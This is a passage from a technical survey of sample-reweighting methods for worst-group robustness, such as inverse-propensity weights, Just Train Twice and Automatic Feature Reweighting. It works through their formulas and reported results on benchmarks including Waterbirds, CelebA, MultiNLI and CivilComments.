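| Attribute-share | 0.54 | 0.60 | 6.33 | 3.04 | 36% |
| Cell-share | 0.45 | 0.75 | 5.29 | 3.79 | 39% |
| Reweighing | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 98% |

A toxic comment that mentions an identity gets less than the average weight in two rows and more than three times the average in the other two. Most of that difference comes from balancing the classes. Class balancing alone, ignoring identities, would give every toxic comment a weight of 4.4 and every non-toxic one 0.56, and would reduce the effective sample size to 40%.

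CelebA shows the same spread for a truly rare group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for all four of its groups. Calculated from those counts, a blond man's weight is 8.7 with class shares, 24.6 with attribute shares, 29.3 with cell shares and 7.3 with reweighing. All four are oracle weights, so a comparison with oracle weights is incomplete unless the denominator is stated.

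Only class-share and cell-share weights can be computed from error counts alone. The other two require knowing which cells in different classes have the same attribute value. Misclassification alone doesn't identify them, because misclassified landbirds tend to be on water and misclassified waterbirds on land. With two classes, one can use the first-stage model's predicted class as the attribute. In the example above, each error in class A would then get a weight of 29.9 with attribute shares and 15.0 with reweighing, and each error in class B would get 8.4 and 12.6, respectively. Across the four weightings, the weight of an error in class B ranges from 8.4 to 25 for the same set of mistakes.

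### Stabilised weights and what cancels

Epidemiologists choose between similar versions of the weight. In *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins estimate how much body weight people gain after they quit smoking, using data on 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit. Quitting corresponds to the spurious attribute, and nine characteristics recorded beforehand, such as age and cigarettes per day, correspond to the class. The plain inverse propensity weights run from 1.05 to 16.7 and average 2.

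Multiplying each weight by the overall probability of quitting, or of not quitting, gives *stabilised* weights. They range from 0.33 to 4.30 and average 1. In our notation they are p(s)/p(s | y), the same formula as reweighing. The estimated effect of quitting is 3.4 kg with either set of weights (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.5), compared with 2.5 kg without weighting.

The two estimates agree because the stabilising factor is constant among those who quit and among those who did not. The analysis compares the two groups' weighted averages, and a constant factor cancels out of each. Hernán and Robins point out that stabilised weights can improve precision only if the model does not have a separate parameter for each average.

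Part of this carries over to classifiers. For an input with attribute value s, weighting multiplies the odds of class 1 against class 0 by w(s, 1)/w(s, 0), so any factor in the weight that depends only on s cancels. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and an attribute that is visible in the input, class-share weights would therefore produce the same classifier as reweighing, and attribute-share weights would produce the same classifier as cell-share weights.

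| Weighting | Odds of "toxic", identity mentioned | Odds of "toxic", no identity |
|---|---|---|
| Class-share or reweighing | × 0.65 | × 1.49 |
| Attribute-share or cell-share | × 5.1 | × 11.7 |

The second row is the first multiplied by 7.8, the ratio of the class sizes. In this ideal case, the choice among four denominators reduces to a choice between two class proportions, and moving the decision threshold would have the same effect.

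In practice, the classifier uses the same parameters for every attribute value and sees few examples of some groups, so the factor that depends on s can still influence what it learns. This favours reweighing over class-share weights when one attribute value is rare in every class. In MultiNLI, sentence pairs with negation make up only 7% of the training set. Class-share weights give them half the total weight, while reweighing leaves them at 7%. Reweighing changes the data distribution less, but errors on the rare pairs also count for less in the training loss.

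Hernán and Robins recommend checking that stabilised weights average 1, because a different average can indicate a misspecified propensity model or people with almost no chance of receiving one of the treatments. The check is of little use for weights based on counts, which average exactly 1 unless a cell is empty. If the first-stage model makes no errors in a class, the cell for that class's errors is empty. Class-share weights then give every example in the class a weight of 0.5, which halves the class's influence relative to the others.

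### When a common factor matters

The formula Zhou and Zhu print for CCR's second stage divides by p̂ but leaves out the K that appears in the derivation. The weights therefore average 2 when p̂ is a share of the class and 4 when it is a share of the data set. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not move its minimum, but it can still affect the result, because training rarely stops exactly at the minimum and the objective rarely consists of this loss alone.

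With plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss L by four makes the steps four times as large, as quadrupling the learning rate would. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, does not grow with the loss, so its relative strength falls to a quarter. Minimising 4L plus a penalty is the same as minimising L plus a quarter of the penalty.

The Adam optimiser, by contrast, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in the example weights cancels, apart from the effect of a small term that Adam adds to prevent division by zero. The factor also cancels in AdamW, a common variant that applies weight decay as a separate step. If the penalty is part of the loss instead, Adam rescales the sum of the two gradients, so the factor still changes the balance between the weighted loss and the penalty.

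CCR's table of settings lists learning rates from 0.003 to 0.2 and a weight decay of zero or 0.0001, but not the optimiser. On CivilComments the weight decay is zero, so a missing factor of 2 or 4 could matter only through the step size, and tuning the learning rate would compensate for it. The weight multiplies both the classification loss and the term for causal features, so the balance between them does not change either. A reimplementation that normalised the weights but kept the published learning rate could still train too slowly.

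Some implementations divide the weighted loss of a batch by the sum of the weights in that batch. This cancels any constant factor in the weights, but it makes the divisor depend on which examples are in the batch. Suppose a batch has 32 examples, as in CCR, all from a class with 2% errors, such as class B. About half of such batches have no errors, and dividing by their small total weight doubles the influence of the correct examples. A batch with one error has a large total weight, which reduces that error's influence. Averaged over batches, the errors get about 31% of the weight instead of the intended half. Dividing by a constant computed once over the training set avoids this.

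### Class balancing on its own

If a denominator also balances the classes, some of the gain in WGA may not come from finding minority groups. Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect of class balancing alone. They compared ERM with sampling small classes more often and with discarding examples from large classes until all classes were the same size. They also balanced the groups by sampling, using true group labels. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by WGA on a validation set with group labels.

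| Test WGA | ERM | Classes balanced by sampling | Classes balanced by discarding | Groups balanced by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 84.3% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.0% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.5% | 51.2% | 72.0% |

On CivilComments, balancing the classes by sampling raised WGA by 6.2 points, compared with 10.7 points from balancing the true groups. The result was within 0.3 points of the 67.8% that Liu and colleagues' two-stage method scored in the same experiments. An estimator whose weights balance the classes could therefore gain several points on this data set even if its error set contained no more minority examples than expected by chance.

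MultiNLI shows roughly how noisy these results are. Its classes are already so even that equalising them discards only 309 of 206,175 examples, yet WGA is 2.7 points lower than with ERM. Class balance cannot explain a change of that size, and with this much noise the 0.6-point gain on Waterbirds is uninformative. The gain on CelebA is also smaller than the 3.7-point standard deviation of the ERM result.

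Both forms of class balancing give the classes equal weight, but their results on CivilComments differ by 16 points. Discarding examples removes about 87% of the non-toxic comments, and with them most of what the model could learn about harmless mentions of identities. So two methods can give every cell the same share of the loss and still produce very different classifiers.

The ERM scores in this table are much higher than the earlier ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, mainly because Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings. When they used average validation accuracy instead, WGA fell by an average of 13.1 points for class-balanced sampling and 15.6 for ERM across the four data sets.

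LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared the same two techniques with a weighted loss, but without such tuning. They used standard settings and did not stop training early. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the smaller class more often and weighting its loss more heavily both made WGA collapse during training to a level no better than without balancing. Weighting and sampling have the same expected loss and followed similar paths.

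LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. Class balancing weights each blond man 5.7 times as heavily as a person who is not blond, and a large network can memorise all 1,387 of their faces. Cell-share weights increase this ratio much further, so they carry the same risk. The risk may be smaller for CCR, which retrains only a small last layer.

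Discarding examples worked well on CelebA and badly on Waterbirds because of the sizes of their groups. The larger class in CelebA, people who are not blond, is split almost evenly between women and men. Cutting it down therefore takes examples only from large groups, and blond men's share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds the larger class is landbirds, and cutting it to the size of the smaller class reduces a rare group, landbirds on water, from 184 examples to about 56.

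LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards only part of the larger class and then samples the remaining data so that the classes are balanced. The best class ratio after discarding was 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, with a WGA of 81.1%, and 3 to 1 on CivilComments, with a WGA of 77.6%. On CelebA, discarding until the classes were equal in size remained best, at 74.1%. Selecting by the accuracy of the worst *class*, which needs no group labels, chose these same methods on all three data sets. The class weight can therefore be tuned separately from the estimate of the groups, and a fair comparison of estimators would do so or at least hold the class weight fixed.

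### Which groups pay for the correction

Making the attribute and label independent lowers the predicted probability of a class for some groups and raises it for others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied who is made worse off in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They used Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, which keeps both class and attribute proportions unchanged, so their results do not apply directly to weights that balance the classes.

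They simulated 3,000 data sets in which a model predicts a fairly rare event, such as an illness, for two groups. In the most striking case, the event occurs in 13.5% of the minority, which makes up 20% of the examples, and in 10% of the majority. With logistic regression, reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but 74% of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, too little to reveal the shift.

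The weights determine the size of the shift. For a correctly specified logistic regression that includes the group as an input, reweighing moves a group's log-odds by the difference between the overall log-odds of the event and the group's own. The overall rate is close to that of the larger group, so the smaller group moves further. In this case the minority had the higher rate, and its log-odds fell by 0.26 while its miss rate rose by 6.1 points. When the higher-rate group was the majority, its log-odds fell by only 0.07 and its miss rate rose by 2.0 points. The miss rate of a higher-rate minority also rose with the other five types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tested, by 3.9 to 6.2 points.

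In these simulations, unlike in the benchmarks, the difference in rates between the groups is real and persists in the test data, so a model that ignores it loses useful information. When the attribute is spurious, the weights are meant to make the model ignore that difference. The model in the simulations also receives the group as an input, while an image or text classifier has to infer the attribute.

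The direction of the shift still matters for WGA. On CivilComments, reweighing and class-share weights multiply the odds of "toxic" by 0.65 for comments that mention an identity. The model should then flag fewer harmless comments of this kind and miss more toxic ones. Cell-share weights multiply the same odds by 5.1, which should have the opposite effect. If the worst group under ERM is toxic comments that mention an identity, class-share weights based on the true groups could lower WGA while cell-share weights raise it.

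## Just Train Twice: one tuned multiplier for every misclassified example

Just Train Twice (JTT), introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2021, gives every misclassified example the same multiplier, whatever its class. The multiplier is tuned by searching over several values, rather than calculated from counts like the weights in the last two sections.

Some earlier methods also used one model's failures to train another, but they updated both models together or deliberately biased the first. JTT needs only two ordinary training runs. Newer estimators, including CCR's error count, keep JTT's two stages but change how the first stage sets the weights.

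### The procedure

1. Train a model by ERM for T epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. Run the model on the training set and collect the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in the error set m times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set by ERM, starting again from the original pretrained network.

JTT adds only two settings to ERM, T and m, and reduces to ERM when m = 1. The two models share an architecture, a learning rate and a regularisation strength, although Liu and colleagues sometimes train them with different optimisers on text data. T has to be small enough that the first model still misclassifies some examples. On Waterbirds, the first model still makes mistakes after 60 epochs because the learning rate is very low and the penalty on large parameters is very strong.

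JTT keeps the error set fixed throughout the second stage, and its WGA on Waterbirds was 86.7%. Liu and colleagues also tried recomputing the set from the current model during training. Updating it every 10 or 20 epochs lowered WGA to 77.1% and 72.1%, while updating it every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%.

Across the four benchmarks, JTT closed 75% of the WGA gap between ERM and group DRO, a method that uses true group labels to minimise the worst group's loss. The 75% figure comes from the revised paper; the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%.

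### The propensity that a multiplier implies

If a share e of a class is misclassified, class-share weights make each misclassified example count (1 − e)/e times as much as a correct one from the same class. JTT uses the same multiplier m in every class, so the two schemes agree only in a class where (1 − e)/e = m, or e = 1/(m + 1). That error share is 1.0% for a multiplier of 100, 2.0% for 50, and 14.3% for 6.

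In the earlier two-class example, the ratios were 19 for class A and 49 for class B, so no single multiplier can match both. With m = 19, the errors in class B have 28% of their class's weight instead of half. With m = 49, the errors in class A have 72% of theirs. Any value in between is too high for class A and too low for class B.

The multiplier m also changes the balance between the classes. It increases the total weight of a class with error share e by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)e, so the class with the larger error share gains a larger share of the total. Class A has 25% of the examples, but it gets 32% of the weight with m = 19 and 37% with m = 49.

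When m is tuned, the weights are no longer inverse probabilities, so the unbiasedness argument no longer applies. Tuning also requires a validation set with group labels. However, the weights are more stable. If a class has only one misclassified example, JTT gives it a weight of m instead of half the weight of the class. Because m is tuned directly for WGA, it can also compensate for an error set that misses part of the minority or for classes of unequal size.

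### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which groups the examples in the first stage's error set belonged to. In the table below, recall is the fraction of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the fraction of the error set that belongs to the worst group. The worst group in each dataset is the one with the lowest test accuracy under ERM: waterbirds on land, blond men, neutral sentence pairs with a negation, and toxic comments that mention Christians.

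| Data set | T | m | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The sample command for MultiNLI in the code that Liu and colleagues released uses a multiplier of 4, not 6.

The error set has high recall but low precision for minority examples. Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision because giving extra weight to a majority example does little harm. In JTT, some of the majority examples even help. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the error set, so we can work out approximate counts for Waterbirds.

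| Group | Training images | In error set | Share of training set | Share after copying errors 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

The error set contains about half of the images from the two minority groups, but these make up less than half of the set. Most of the other errors are waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation but belong to the smaller class. Even so, copying the errors nearly removes the correlation. Waterbirds go from 2% to 56% of the images with a land background, and from 85% to 67% of those with a water background. Copying also reduces the effective sample size to about 360, or 7% of the training set.

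When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The group proportions therefore matter much more than which images represent each group.

Just Train Twice also tests copying only the examples that break the spurious correlation, identified by their true labels. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. It did worse because using one multiplier for both minority groups doesn't correct the class imbalance. On CelebA it worsens the imbalance, since the examples that break the correlation include 71,629 women who are not blond and only 1,387 blond men.

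The same calculation for every data set gives the error share of each class and the multiplier that would match it. The CivilComments shares cover only comments that mention an identity.

| Data set and class | Error share | Matching multiplier | Chosen multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, landbirds | 2% | 50 | 100 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 17% | 5 | 100 |
| CelebA, not blond | 1.4% | 70 | 50 |
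| CelebA, blond | 49% | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | 34% | 1.9 | 6 |
| MultiNLI, neutral | 33% | 2.1 | 6 |
| MultiNLI, entailment | 22% | 3.6 | 6 |
| CivilComments, non-toxic | under 1% | over 100 | 6 |
| CivilComments, toxic | 96% | 0.04 | 6 |

None of the chosen multipliers is close to the matching value for every class, and most are far above it for at least one. JTT's success is therefore poor evidence that inverse class shares are the right weights.

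On CivilComments, the first-stage model called almost every comment non-toxic, so its error set was nearly the same as the toxic class. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.8 to 1, so a multiplier of 6 on the errors works much like a class weight. This may be why class-balanced sampling nearly matched JTT in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. Class-share weights computed from the same errors would instead give half the toxic class's weight to the 4% of toxic comments that the model got right.

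CelebA is a similar case. Copying raises the share of blond people in the data from 15% to about 73%, but the link with gender is as strong as before. The odds of being blond are 15 times higher for women than for men before copying and about 17 times higher after. Here the multiplier mainly shifts weight towards the rarer class.

On MultiNLI, the first-stage model misclassified about 40% of the contradictions without a negation and only 6% of those with one. The error set therefore over-represents the majority group of that class, as expected.

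### Sensitivity to T and to the multiplier

Liu and colleagues varied T, the number of epochs used to train the first model, from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range, because the error set becomes less informative when the first model has learned too little or too much.

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, call this sensitivity a major drawback. Their method, BAM, gives each training example a separate variable, which is added to the model's output during the first stage. These variables can fit the labels of hard examples, so the loss can fall without the network learning them. BAM then continues training the same network instead of starting again. Without the extra variables, its WGA on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% at T = 80 to 68.9% at T = 120. With a large coefficient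 on them, it stayed between 88.5% and 88.8%.

BAM also provides the closest available evidence on the multiplier, since it copies its error set in the same way as JTT.

| Multiplier in BAM | WGA on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80.1% |
| 30 to 60 | 83.8% to 87.6% |
| 70 to 180 | 88.4% to 90.1% |

A multiplier that is too small does more harm than one that is too large, perhaps because the errors' share of the total weight rises more slowly as the multiplier grows. With an error set like JTT's, which has about 260 of the 4,795 images, that share is 53% at a multiplier of 20, 80% at 70 and 91% at 180. Above 70, large changes in the multiplier hardly alter the mixture. This range may be different for data sets with larger error sets.

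Choosing T assumes that ERM learns the minority groups late. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports the opposite on CivilComments, where WGA falls during training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to the collapse under class-balanced sampling described earlier, and conclude that JTT's assumption may hold only with a suitable class-balancing method.

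JTT's results also vary between runs with identical settings. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, its best configuration on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs, compared with 2.2 for class-balanced sampling.

### How many group labels the tuning needs

JTT trains without group labels but depends on them to choose T, m, the learning rate, the regularisation strength and the stopping point. When Liu and colleagues chose these by mean validation accuracy instead, WGA fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found an average drop of 19.7 points over the four benchmarks, a larger drop than for ERM.

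The validation set can be small. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with a fraction of the labels:

| Validation set used | WGA on Waterbirds | WGA on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth of the CelebA validation set is 993. If the Waterbirds validation images have the same class proportions as the training set, about 14 of the 119 show waterbirds on land. A twentieth of the Waterbirds set would include only about seven such images, so misclassifying one more would lower that group's accuracy by about 14 points.

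So few labels are enough to tune JTT partly because the search is narrow. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried T = 40, 50 and 60, the range where JTT works well. On the two text data sets, they tried T = 1 and 2 and multipliers of 4, 5 and 6. On a new data set, someone would have to find a sensible range first. The chosen multiplier was the largest one tried on both text data sets, and the chosen T was the largest one tried on every benchmark except CelebA, so better values may lie outside these ranges.

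Li, Liu and Hu propose choosing the settings with the smallest difference in validation accuracy between classes, which requires no group labels. In their runs, using this criterion instead of validation WGA changed JTT's test WGA from 86.8% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 78.7% to 75.4% on CelebA and from 68.1% to 66.5% on MultiNLI. The losses on CelebA and MultiNLI are far smaller than those from tuning on mean accuracy. The criterion suits JTT because much of the multiplier's effect is to rebalance the classes.

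Group labels also help only if they record the right attribute. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested four methods that use group labels in training and found that some ways of defining the groups gave worse results than ERM. JTT needs the labels only for tuning, but whoever annotates the validation set still has to know which spurious correlation to look for.

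### Copying examples instead of weighting their loss

Liu and colleagues write the second stage as a weighted loss but implement it by copying the misclassified examples. The two methods would be identical if every training step used the whole data set, but networks train on small random batches, where the methods differ.

JTT uses batches of 64 images on Waterbirds. With a weighted loss, about half of the batches would contain none of the 49 misclassified waterbirds on land, and the rest would usually contain one or two, each counting 100 times as much as a correctly classified image. With copying, a batch contains about ten copies of these images, all with a weight of 1. The gradient points in the same direction on average but varies much less from batch to batch.

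*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that resampling and weighting can lead training to different minima. In its simplest example, the loss has one parameter and two minima. The group that determines the better minimum makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its examples need a weight of 6. The paper's stability conditions imply that training stays near the better minimum for learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 2/6, or 0.33, with weighting. At a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training moved to the worse minimum and resampled training did not.

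In this example, weighting divides the highest stable learning rate by the weight. On Waterbirds, JTT gives misclassified examples about 16 times the average weight, so a weighted version might need a much lower learning rate. But a real network is far more complicated, and LaBonte and colleagues found that sampling and weighting behaved similarly when they balanced classes.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared upsampling with upweighting on machine translation, where one language pair had far less data than the other. Upsampling the smaller pair reduced the variance of the gradient's size between batches from 2.25 to 0.62 and made training converge faster. Aggressive upsampling also overfitted the smaller pair sooner. Given enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. JTT runs the same risk of overfitting on Waterbirds, where it uses no data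 augmentation, so the 100 copies of each misclassified image are identical.

Copying also makes epochs longer. On Waterbirds, a second-stage epoch has about 30,300 images instead of 4,795, so JTT takes over six times as many training steps as ERM in the same number of epochs. In addition, copying changes the mix of images in the batch averages that the network's normalisation layers use to rescale features. Weighting the loss does not change this mix, so a comparison that puts JTT's multiplier into a weighted loss tests a slightly different method.

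## Automatic Feature Reweighting: weights that fall smoothly with the first model's confidence

Error counting and JTT reduce each prediction to right or wrong, so a narrow miss gets the same weight as a confident mistake. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023), instead gives each example a weight that falls exponentially as the first-stage model's probability for the correct class rises.

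### The procedure and the formula

1. Split the training set at random into two parts, with 80% and 20% of the examples.
2. Train a network by ERM on the larger part until it converges.
3. Run the network on the smaller part and record cᵢ, the probability it gives to the true class of each example i.
4. Freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on the smaller part with a weighted loss.

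The weight of example i is

μᵢ = βᵢ exp(−γcᵢ) / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(−γcⱼ),

where βᵢ is one over the number of held-out examples in the same class as i. The second stage minimises

Σᵢ μᵢLᵢ + λ‖φ − φ₀‖²,

where φ stands for the parameters of the last layer and φ₀ for their values after the first stage.

The exponent γ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, no example can weigh more than exp(γ) times as much as another from its class. This limit is 7.4 at γ = 2 and 2,981 at γ = 8, whereas inverse probabilities have no such built-in limit. The factor β corrects for class size. At γ = 0, the weights depend only on β, and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining of the last layer. The denominator makes the weights sum to 1. Without it, raising γ would shrink the weighted loss and so strengthen the penalty relative to it.

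AFR takes little extra compute, because the same first-stage network can be reused for every setting of γ and λ. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR took an average of 6% longer to train than ERM, while JTT took 205% longer.

### Why the weights need held-out data

A converged network gives nearly all of its training examples a confidence close to 1. If every confidence lay between 0.99 and 1, the weights at γ = 4 would differ by at most 4% within a class. JTT avoids this by stopping the first stage early or regularising it heavily. AFR trains the first stage normally and relies on the network doing worse on *new* minority examples than on new majority ones.

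The split resembles the cross-fitting used in studies of treatment effects, but with a single division of the data. The first model never trains on the examples that receive weights, and the last layer is retrained only on those examples. Zhou and Zhu evaluate CCR's first-stage model on the same data it was trained on, so AFR's formula could lose much of the advantage of using held-out examples inside CCR.

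Retraining on new data might also help, whatever the weights. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages. Retraining the last layer clearly raised WGA only when the held-out set had a better group balance than the first-stage training set. They conclude that AFR works because its weights implicitly balance the groups, but they infer this from the formula and did not run AFR.

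### What the penalty does

The penalty limits how far the last layer can move from its starting point, φ₀. At the minimum of the second-stage loss, the penalty's gradient, 2λ(φ − φ₀), cancels the weighted average of the examples' gradients. Because the weights sum to 1, the length of this average is at most G, the length of the longest single gradient. The last layer therefore ends up within G/(2λ) of φ₀. This bound holds for any weights, so it limits the benefit of good weights as well as the harm from bad ones.

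Without some regularisation, the weights might have no effect. The last layer of the network used for Waterbirds has 2,048 inputs, while the held-out fifth of the data has 959 images. A linear classifier with more inputs than images can usually fit every image, so weighting can fail here as it does in very large networks. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) states more generally that reweighting usually needs sufficient regularisation to have a practical effect.

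Qiu and colleagues removed the penalty and early stopping in separate runs:

| WGA | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| No penalty | 90.1% | 81.3% | 71.1% |
| No early stopping | 89.9% | 80.0% | 71.1% |

Each run kept the other safeguard, so the small losses do not show that restraint is unnecessary. The implementation also clips the gradient to a length of 1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 and 500 steps on Waterbirds, the last layer can move at most a distance of 5 even without a penalty.

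MultiNLI loses the most, and its weights are also the most extreme. For this dataset, Qiu and colleagues searched γ from 100 to 100,000 and λ up to 50. Even at γ = 100, an example with a confidence of 0.05 has less than 1% of the weight of one with a confidence of zero. Nearly all the weight goes to examples that the first-stage model got confidently wrong, so strong regularization towards the original layer is useful.

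However, the penalty favours features that vary more, because changing the output through a feature that varies little takes a larger change in its parameter. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this effect for an ordinary penalty on parameter size, and show that the favoured features may be the spurious ones. They also tested a version of AFR that trains to convergence instead of stopping early. Whitening the features first, which makes them uncorrelated and equally variable, improved this version's WGA on Waterbirds but made no statistically significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

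### Four examples at two exponents

Suppose four held-out examples belong to a class where the first-stage model misclassifies 5% of examples, as in class A of the earlier example. There are two classes, so the model is right about an example if its confidence is above 0.5. The table gives each weight relative to the weight of the example with the highest confidence.

| Probability of true class | Error counting | AFR, γ = 2 | AFR, γ = 8 |
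|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 3.7 | 181 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 6.0 | 1,339 |

If these four examples were the whole data set, the last one would have 48% of the total weight at γ = 2 and 87% at γ = 8. The effective sample size would be 2.9 examples at γ = 2 and 1.3 at γ = 8.

Error counting's weights jump at a confidence of 0.5, so if an example's confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its weight rises 19-fold. The same change raises AFR's weight by 4% at γ = 2 and 17% at γ = 8. AFR's weights are therefore less sensitive to small changes in the first-stage model, but error counting adapts to how rare the errors are. In class B, where the error share is 2%, a misclassified example would weigh 49 times as much as a correct one, while the two AFR columns would stay the same.

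### In what sense the weights estimate a propensity

Zhou and Zhu describe AFR as a special case of their weighted loss, with a heuristic estimate of the propensity. Within a class, the propensity implied by an AFR weight is proportional to exp(γcᵢ). AFR therefore assigns propensities to examples rather than groups, so two waterbirds on land with different confidences get different propensities, even though the probability of a land background among waterbirds is a single number.

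Within a class, AFR's weights don't depend directly on group size. If a small minority group doubled in size and the model's confidence in each image stayed the same, AFR would leave the relative weights within the class unchanged, whereas weighting by inverse group share would roughly halve the group's weights relative to the majority's.

The weights can still match inverse shares *on average*. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.95 in every example it gets right and 0.05 in every example it gets wrong. An error then weighs exp(0.9γ) times as much as a correct example, which equals the inverse-share ratio (1 − e)/e when

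γ = ln((1 − e)/e) / 0.9.

This gives 3.3 for class A, whose error share is 5%, and 4.3 for class B, so no single exponent suits both classes, just as no single multiplier did in JTT.

| γ | Errors' share of weight in class A | Errors' share of weight in class B | Class A's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 11% | 53% |
| 4 | 66% | 43% | 62% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 71% |

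The last column shows that raising γ also unbalances the classes. The factor β equalizes their total weights only at γ = 0. At higher γ, a class's total weight is proportional to its average value of exp(−γc), so the class that the model predicts worse gets more than half of the weight.

Both effects appear on Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues report that at γ = 4.4, landbirds on land had 23% of the weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each of the two waterbird groups 31%, so waterbirds together had 62%. Based on the number of images in each group, the average image of a waterbird on land received about 19 times as much weight as one of a waterbird on water, which is the ratio that weighting by inverse group share would give. The average image of a landbird on water received about 12 times as much weight as one of a landbird on land, instead of 19.

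Even if the weights in each group added up to the correct total, the loss would still be biased, because the weights also vary within each group. Take a group in which half the examples have a confidence of 0.95 and half have 0.3. Its average loss at the start of the second stage is 0.63, but with AFR's weights at γ = 2 it is 0.96. Examples with a high loss get high weights, so the weighted average overstates the loss of any group whose examples differ in confidence.

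Varying the weights within groups may be an advantage. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* proposes another method that does this. On Waterbirds, the method gives fairly high weights to majority images whose backgrounds are hard to classify as land or water, and the paper suggests that this flexibility helps explain the method's high WGA. The JTT experiment with random replacement images suggests otherwise, since it hardly mattered which images represented each group.

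Matching the inverse shares may not be the right goal anyway. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied how to weight a rare class when retraining a last layer on limited data. If the rare class makes up a fraction π of n examples and the layer has d inputs, with δ = d/n, the weight ratio that equalises the two classes' errors is

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

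For a class with 20% of the data and one feature for every five examples, the ratio is 7, while inverse frequencies give 4. The formula assumes normally distributed features and a squared loss, and it applies to classes, not groups. It also requires δ to be below 2π, because with less data no weight is large enough to equalise the errors. Still, it gives a reason why a tuned exponent could beat a perfect propensity estimate.

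### How much the exponent matters

Qiu and colleagues describe AFR as robust to the exponent γ. With no penalty, worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds was near its maximum by γ = 6 and stayed well above ERM's for every value from 0 to 30. The effective sample size fell steeply until γ reached about 6, then levelled off because the same poorly predicted images still held most of the weight. On CelebA, WGA was almost constant across values of γ.

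These curves depend on early stopping, for which Qiu and colleagues chose the step with the highest validation WGA. In another experiment they trained for a fixed 100 steps with no penalty:

| Setting | WGA on Waterbirds | WGA on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| γ = 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| γ = 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| γ = 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| γ = 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

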